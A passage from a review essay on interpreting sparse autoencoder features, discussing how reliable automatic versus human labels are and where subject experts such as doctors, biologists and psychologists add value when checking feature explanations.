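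| Three researchers combined | 0.62 |

Reliability fell at the automatic labelling step. Kim and colleagues point out that the boundaries of the rarest categories depended on as few as two hand labels, and that the classifier then applied them to the whole SAE. From P1's three hand labels for missed syntax, the classifier assigned that category to 70 features, and from P2's six, to 1,187. The automatic labels may be more reliable on the rest of the SAE, because DECODE picks out ambiguous features for people to label. Nobody has checked a random sample of the automatic labels, though P1 suggested adding such a check to the tool.

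The result for three researchers combined comes mainly from having more hand labels rather than from consensus. Across the three sessions, replacing automatic labels with hand labels produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting produced a net gain of nine. Only 33 features had labels from more than one researcher, too few to show how much a panel improves on one person. Every feature in the comparison had a hand label from someone, so the combined result contains no automatic labels, and the 0.62 does not measure the quality of the labels for the other 16,151 features.

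Human review caught many noisy features that were missed when only the scores were used. Of the features labelled noisy in the comparison set, using the scores alone identified 10 percent and put 58 percent under "well-explained", while the researchers identified 67 to 87 percent. The researchers were also stricter with good features, recognising 55 to 75 percent of the well-explained ones, compared with 84 percent using the scores. Agreement between researchers (kappa) ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, and they differed mainly in how strict they were about these two categories.

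Seeing the models' consensus phrases could also mislead a researcher. P2 read these phrases before the texts. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and P2 found few matches and rejected the explanations. P2 later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. P2 made similar reversals on two other features. P1 and P3, who formed their own ideas from the texts first, made none. Kim and colleagues recommend starting with the texts, though their evidence is limited to one person's reversals on three features.

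People who read the texts first can still find meaningless patterns, as the annotators in the BERT study did with random directions. DECODE reduces this risk by showing texts from the whole range of activation strengths. However, all of these texts activate the feature, so a researcher and three explainers could agree on a pattern that is just as common in texts that don't activate it. P3 asked for a way to enter new text and see whether the feature activates. Unlike agreement between readers, this would test an interpretation against the feature itself.

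## The case for involving experts in the model's subject

Anyone who tests an explanation on new inputs has to choose which ones to try. For feature 4,127, a pharmacist might try "5,000 units of heparin" and "adrenaline 1 in 1,000", because medical texts often state amounts in these forms. An interpretability researcher might think only of milligrams. The pharmacist is a subject expert, someone who knows the field that the model's inputs come from, whether or not they know anything about neural networks.

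Subject experts matter most for specialised models, such as those that read X-rays or protein sequences, because most interpretability researchers cannot tell whether an explanation of such a model is sensible. There is little research on what the experts add. In some studies, experts checked text written by language models, but several of the most informative studies used pictures, puzzles or database labels, so their findings apply to written explanations only by analogy.

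### Real signs and confounds

An explanation can correctly describe what a model responds to without revealing that the model is responding to the wrong thing. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes several such cases. The study covered eight tasks, including detecting cataracts, high blood pressure and low haemoglobin, using chest X-rays and photographs of the eye and retina. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier, then an image generator guided by it, and searched for the generator settings that most changed the classifier's prediction. They used these settings to redraw real images, making one attribute at a time stronger or weaker. A panel that included a specialist doctor, social scientists and machine-learning engineers discussed what had changed and why it might matter.

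For low haemoglobin, one attribute was fainter blood vessels on the surface of the eye, a known sign, and another was thicker eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also went with a higher predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel suspected that eyeliner was a confound, something that accompanies a condition without being a sign of it.

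Most people would be suspicious of eyeliner as a cue, but explaining another cue took more knowledge. A pale ring around the cornea, common in older people, made the classifier less likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel suggested that this was because the photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease. The programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier.

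"A pale ring around the cornea" would be a true explanation of what the classifier responds to, and it would pass any test of whether it fits the inputs. Lang and colleagues' panel, which included specialists, added a reason to distrust the classifier outside that programme. However, the panel's interpretations are untested hypotheses, and the study did not compare the panel with one that lacked specialists.

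### Explanations that are too general or too specific

An accurate explanation can still miss a distinction that matters in the field. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, and compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. Three of the features respond to the binding site of kinases, a large family of enzymes. "Kinase binding site" is an accurate explanation of all three, but one activates on a structure just before the site's catalytic loop, and the other two activate at different places near the loop. Testing the explanation on random proteins would seldom reveal this difference.

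Three other features shared a database label for the barrel-shaped part of one family of receptors, but only one was specific to that family. The other two also responded to such barrels in other proteins, so the label was too narrow for them. A language model writing an explanation could easily make the same mistake.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models that use 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict outcomes such as death. A language model labelled each feature from the measurements of patients who activated it. Four clinicians rated 30 labels on a five-point scale, and the average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40. Some labels were still too specific, such as "Cardiogenic Shock", a diagnosis that low blood pressure alone does not establish.

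The clinicians agreed only weakly on the ratings, with kappa between 0.11 and 0.47, although kappa is often low when nearly all ratings are 4 or 5. The ratings suggest that most labels were reasonable, but they don't reliably identify the ones that were not. Rating a label's plausibility also does not test whether the label predicts when the feature activates.

### Known and new patterns

A feature that matches no known concept may be noise or a discovery, and only someone familiar with the field can tell which is more likely. The panel assembled by Lang and colleagues recognised narrowed arteries as a known sign of high blood pressure. It did not recognise another attribute, in which paler eyelid margins went with poorly controlled blood sugar, but it suggested a link to disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes. Researchers can test that link.

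In the protein study, apparent errors sometimes turned out to be gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature activates on a single amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. Swiss-Prot listed the pattern for every strongly activating protein except one, but Simon and Zou found it recorded for that protein in a second database, InterPro. A scorer that treated Swiss-Prot as complete would have counted the protein as a false positive and marked down a correct explanation.

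In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tested whether chess experts could learn new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched for concepts, represented as directions in the program's activations, and kept only those that another AI system could learn and that contained information absent from human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted puzzles based on these concepts, and all four did better after studying further examples with solutions.

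The researchers call the study preliminary, and with four players some of the improvement may reflect practice. No step relied on a written explanation. Even so, the design separates two questions that are easy to confuse. A program compared each concept with human games to test whether it was new, and the experts showed whether a person could learn to use it. Weaker players would have been little help with the second question, since they might have failed the puzzles however good the concept was.

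### Contexts that nobody has tested

Experts also know where an explanation is likely to fail. Evo 2 is a model of DNA sequences, and its developers had associated one of its SAE features with prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's. The benchmark study *LAMBDA* tested this feature on a wider set of genomes. In some it activated cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or activated in unrelated places. As a prophage detector, the feature had an average Matthews correlation of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The label "prophage" is useful, but a biologist who relied on it for an untested species could be badly misled.

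Experts do not need to be present for every such test, because others can reuse their work. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), three computer scientists studied a model that grades prostate cancer by the shapes of its glands. They used public collections of tissue images that pathologists had already annotated, including biopsies from an outside hospital and slides from three makes of scanner. Without retraining, features named after the cribriform gland pattern detected it in the outside biopsies with an AUC of 0.849.

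### Cost, disagreement and familiar concepts

The most obvious objection to requiring experts is that there are too many features for them to check. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), a group of GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions of all 16,384 features of a protein model's SAE. At five minutes per feature, one biologist would need 34 working weeks to read and check them. Experts also cost more than software. The software used in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* explains and scores a feature for about nine cents, while one minute of a graduate student's time at $25 an hour costs 42 cents, and a senior doctor's time costs far more.

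Experts also disagree. Zafeiriou and colleagues point out that pathologists often differ on cancers near the boundary between two grades. Their data had outlines from three pathologists for each tissue sample, and they trained the features to predict what share of the three had marked each spot. This preserves disagreement that a single pathologist's labels would have hidden.

A more serious concern is that experts may favour concepts they already use. Zafeiriou and colleagues adjusted their SAE until small groups of features matched patterns that pathologists had outlined. This produced 69 named features and 1,979 unnamed ones. When they removed the named features for a cancer grade, the model's predictions of that grade fell by 49 to 98 percent, more than in any of 20 trials that removed equally active random features. The named features therefore matter a great deal, but about half the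 predictions remained in the weakest case. The unnamed features evidently carry relevant information too, which this method cannot identify.

The intensive-care study suggests that familiar vocabulary can also influence experts' judgements. Yeo and colleagues had a language model explain predictions for individual patients using either the labelled features or importance scores for single measurements. The clinicians preferred the feature-based explanations for their clinical reasoning and practical usefulness, but had no clear preference on faithfulness to the model. In a separate test without the features' labels, the feature-based explanations no longer clearly won, so the preference may owe more to the clinical terms than to a better account of the model.

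Experts can also fail in the opposite way. Lang and colleagues found attributes that clearly changed the classifier's prediction but their specialists could neither describe nor explain. Such an attribute may be a real discovery, and requiring experts to approve every explanation would tend to exclude it.

### Databases in place of experts

Where a field has a good database, researchers can check thousands of features against it with little effort. Simon and Zou used 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot and 50,000 proteins, which they split into two halves. They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 in both halves. Up to 2,548 features per layer passed, compared with at most 46 neurons.

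They then shuffled the model's weights and repeated the process. The shuffled model had hundreds of features for individual amino acids, the equivalent of single words, but none that matched a biological concept. In experiments by Heap and colleagues, fuzzing scores did not separate trained from random language models as clearly. The database did better because it contains concepts that a network can hardly detect unless it has learned something about proteins.

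Using the database still took biological judgement. One feature activates on exactly two positions in a part of certain enzymes that is hundreds of amino acids long. By the usual formula, its recall is 0.011, because it misses nearly all the positions. Simon and Zou decided to count the whole part as found if the feature activated anywhere in it:

recall = parts with at least one correct activation / all such parts

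This raises recall to 1. The change makes sense for a feature that marks a landmark, but someone has to know that the two positions could serve as a landmark.

Swiss-Prot's concepts also covered fewer than 20 percent of the features. For a sample of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions and then use them to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature. The typical correlation was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched the database. However, Claude had database information about each protein, not just the description. The result is encouraging for features outside the database, but Claude both wrote the descriptions and interpreted them.

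### A language model and three psychologists

Language models now have extensive subject knowledge, and some researchers rely on it both to write explanations and to check them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Google's medical model MedGemma wrote and judged the descriptions of features, and the researchers left broader tests validated by clinicians to future work. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), a language model described features using radiologists' reports, and the researchers combined these descriptions into new reports. A specialist radiologist assessed the finished reports, but this assessment does not show whether each feature's description was right.

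The clearest comparison between a language model and experts comes from Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*. They looked for SAE features that control personality traits such as extraversion in a model's writing. They steered the model with each of 723 candidate features at several strengths. Qwen3-235B and three psychologists separately judged whether the answers changed in line with the trait. The psychologists discussed their disagreements and settled on a joint verdict:

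| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen accepted | 103 | 183 |
| Qwen rejected | 35 | 402 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Qwen accepted 75 percent of the features that the psychologists accepted. But the psychologists rejected 64 percent of the features that Qwen accepted, even though its instructions were to reject a feature if unsure. Cohen's kappa between Qwen's decisions and the psychologists' is 0.31, while agreement among the psychologists averaged 0.74 before their discussion.

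These were judgements of steering effects, not of written explanations, and a newer model might do better. The psychologists' knowledge also had limits. The feature the researchers chose for conscientiousness activates mostly on full stops, which nobody could have guessed from its effect on the model's answers.

Results were closer on a simpler task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorted language features into five broad types, such as "semantic" and "syntactic", and two graduate students in computational linguistics checked 500 features per layer. They disagreed with GPT-4 on 14 percent and moved 11 percent of its "semantic" features to another type. That error rate may be acceptable for comparing averages, as the study did, but not for relying on a single feature.

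### If the explainer knows as much as the expert

Two arguments for involving experts are that they can recognise known signs and choose the right level of detail for a label. Both arguments weaken as language models improve. A model that knew as much medicine as the doctors on a panel could also choose the right level of detail, and it could recognise known signs at least as well as they do, since it would have read more of the literature.

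The argument about confounds still partly holds. Textbooks contain the link between eyeliner and sex, but a particular screening programme's referral policy, a hospital's new scanner or an unusual group of patients may appear only in local documents or in the memories of staff. A language model could use this information if someone wrote it down and supplied it, but someone would first have to realise that it mattered. Testing whether people can learn a new concept, as in the chess study, also requires people.

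Independence matters at least as much as knowledge when the expert's job is to catch errors, because a reviewer who makes exactly the same mistakes as the explainer catches none of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* acknowledges this risk in using one language model to classify the features of another, and the risk is presumably greater when one model both writes and judges the explanations.

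Experts are not fully independent of language models, because models learn from the textbooks and papers that experts write. A doctor and a model may both accept "Cardiogenic Shock" because it is the expected diagnosis. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model with strong clinical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source, whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning. Greater knowledge makes a wrong explanation more convincing. The most independent check is to observe how the network responds to a new input or an intervention, and experts are particularly useful for choosing which ones to try.

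No study has varied knowledge and independence separately. The psychologists differed from Qwen in both, and perhaps also in strictness, so their disagreement with it cannot show which difference mattered.

### Where in the process an expert should act

The studies put experts, or data that experts had prepared, at different points:

| Stage | What the experts contributed | Explanations written by a language model? |
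|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Outlines of tissue patterns (Zafeiriou and colleagues) | No |
| Proposing explanations | Interpretations of altered images (Lang and colleagues) | No |
| Designing tests | Database entries and a suitable measure of recall (Simon and Zou) | For 1,200 features |
| Reviewing a sample | Ratings of 30 labels (Yeo and colleagues) | Yes |
| Reviewing every candidate | Verdicts on 723 steering effects (Zhang and colleagues) | No |
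| Approving use | An assessment of finished reports (*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*) | Yes, but not assessed separately |

The evidence for involving experts is best at the first and third stages. Their work there applies to every feature and produces predictions that can turn out to be wrong, such as whether a cribriform feature will detect cribriform glands at another hospital. Its main weakness is that it covers only concepts someone thought to include. Three of the nine tissue patterns in the pathologists' outlines were too rare for Zafeiriou and colleagues to model reliably, and the outlines could not include a pattern that had no name.

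Having experts propose explanations makes more sense for a few important features than for thousands. The panel found the problem with the screening programme this way, and no list of medical concepts would have included it. When experts propose what a model has learned from its data, the most useful member of the panel may be someone who knows how the data came about. Lang and colleagues argue that technical or clinical experts alone would probably not have found all the associations.

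Reviewing a random sample is a cheap way to estimate how many explanations are wrong. If experts find no errors among n explanations, then with 95 percent confidence the error rate in the whole set is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If experts check a random sample of 30 explanations and find no errors, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the overall error rate is 9.5 percent. For a sample of 500, it is 0.6 percent. With 16,384 protein features, more than 1,500 explanations could therefore be wrong even if a sample of 30 contained no errors. This calculation assumes that experts recognise every error, which is doubtful if they see only the explanation. Giving them the detection task as well would help.

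As a compromise for reviewing every candidate, Zhang and colleagues had a psychologist audit the language model's labels and send uncertain cases to a panel of three. This saves time, but the first psychologist sees the model's verdict before forming an opinion, which makes the review less independent and therefore less worthwhile. In the DECODE study, one researcher made mistakes through this kind of influence after reading the models' phrases first.

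No controlled study has compared these stages. A fair comparison would give experts equal time at each stage, on the same features, and measure how well the resulting explanations predict activations and behaviour on inputs that no expert chose.

Expert involvement has the least evidence behind it when the task is approving a model for use, although this is where the law is most likely to require a person. Zafeiriou and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act emphasises human oversight of high-risk systems. A pathologist deciding whether to adopt a grading model could learn from a correct explanation that the model relies on a particular gland pattern, but a fluent, incorrect explanation might lead the pathologist to trust the model more. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare decisions by experts who had and had not read such explanations, using models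 whose faults the researchers already knew.
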